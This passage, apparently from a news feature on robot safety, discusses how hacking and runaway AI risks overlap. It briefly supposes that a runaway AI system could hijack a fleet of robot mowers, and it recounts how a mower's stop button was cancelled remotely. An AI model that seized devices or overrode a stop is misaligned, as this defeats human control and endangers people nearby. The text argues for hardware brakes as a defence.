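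The two dangers also overlap. An intruder who hacked a self-reprogramming robot could change its evaluator, and the robot would then improve itself at whatever the intruder wanted. The freedom that Xiao and colleagues gave their coding agents helps with research but would give an attacker more ways to break in. A runaway AI system might hijack robots instead of building them, because taking over a fleet of mowers is much easier than setting up a motor factory.

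Some safeguards would therefore help with both dangers. Barez wants safety layers that work even when the AI is wrong, such as zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter and a physical brake. If the brake is a switch that cuts power to the motors, it works whether the commands come from an intruder, a faulty policy or a language model that has misjudged where a child's hand is. The Yarbo's stop button failed against Makris because he could cancel the stop from Germany, and it would also have failed if the mower's own software had cancelled it.
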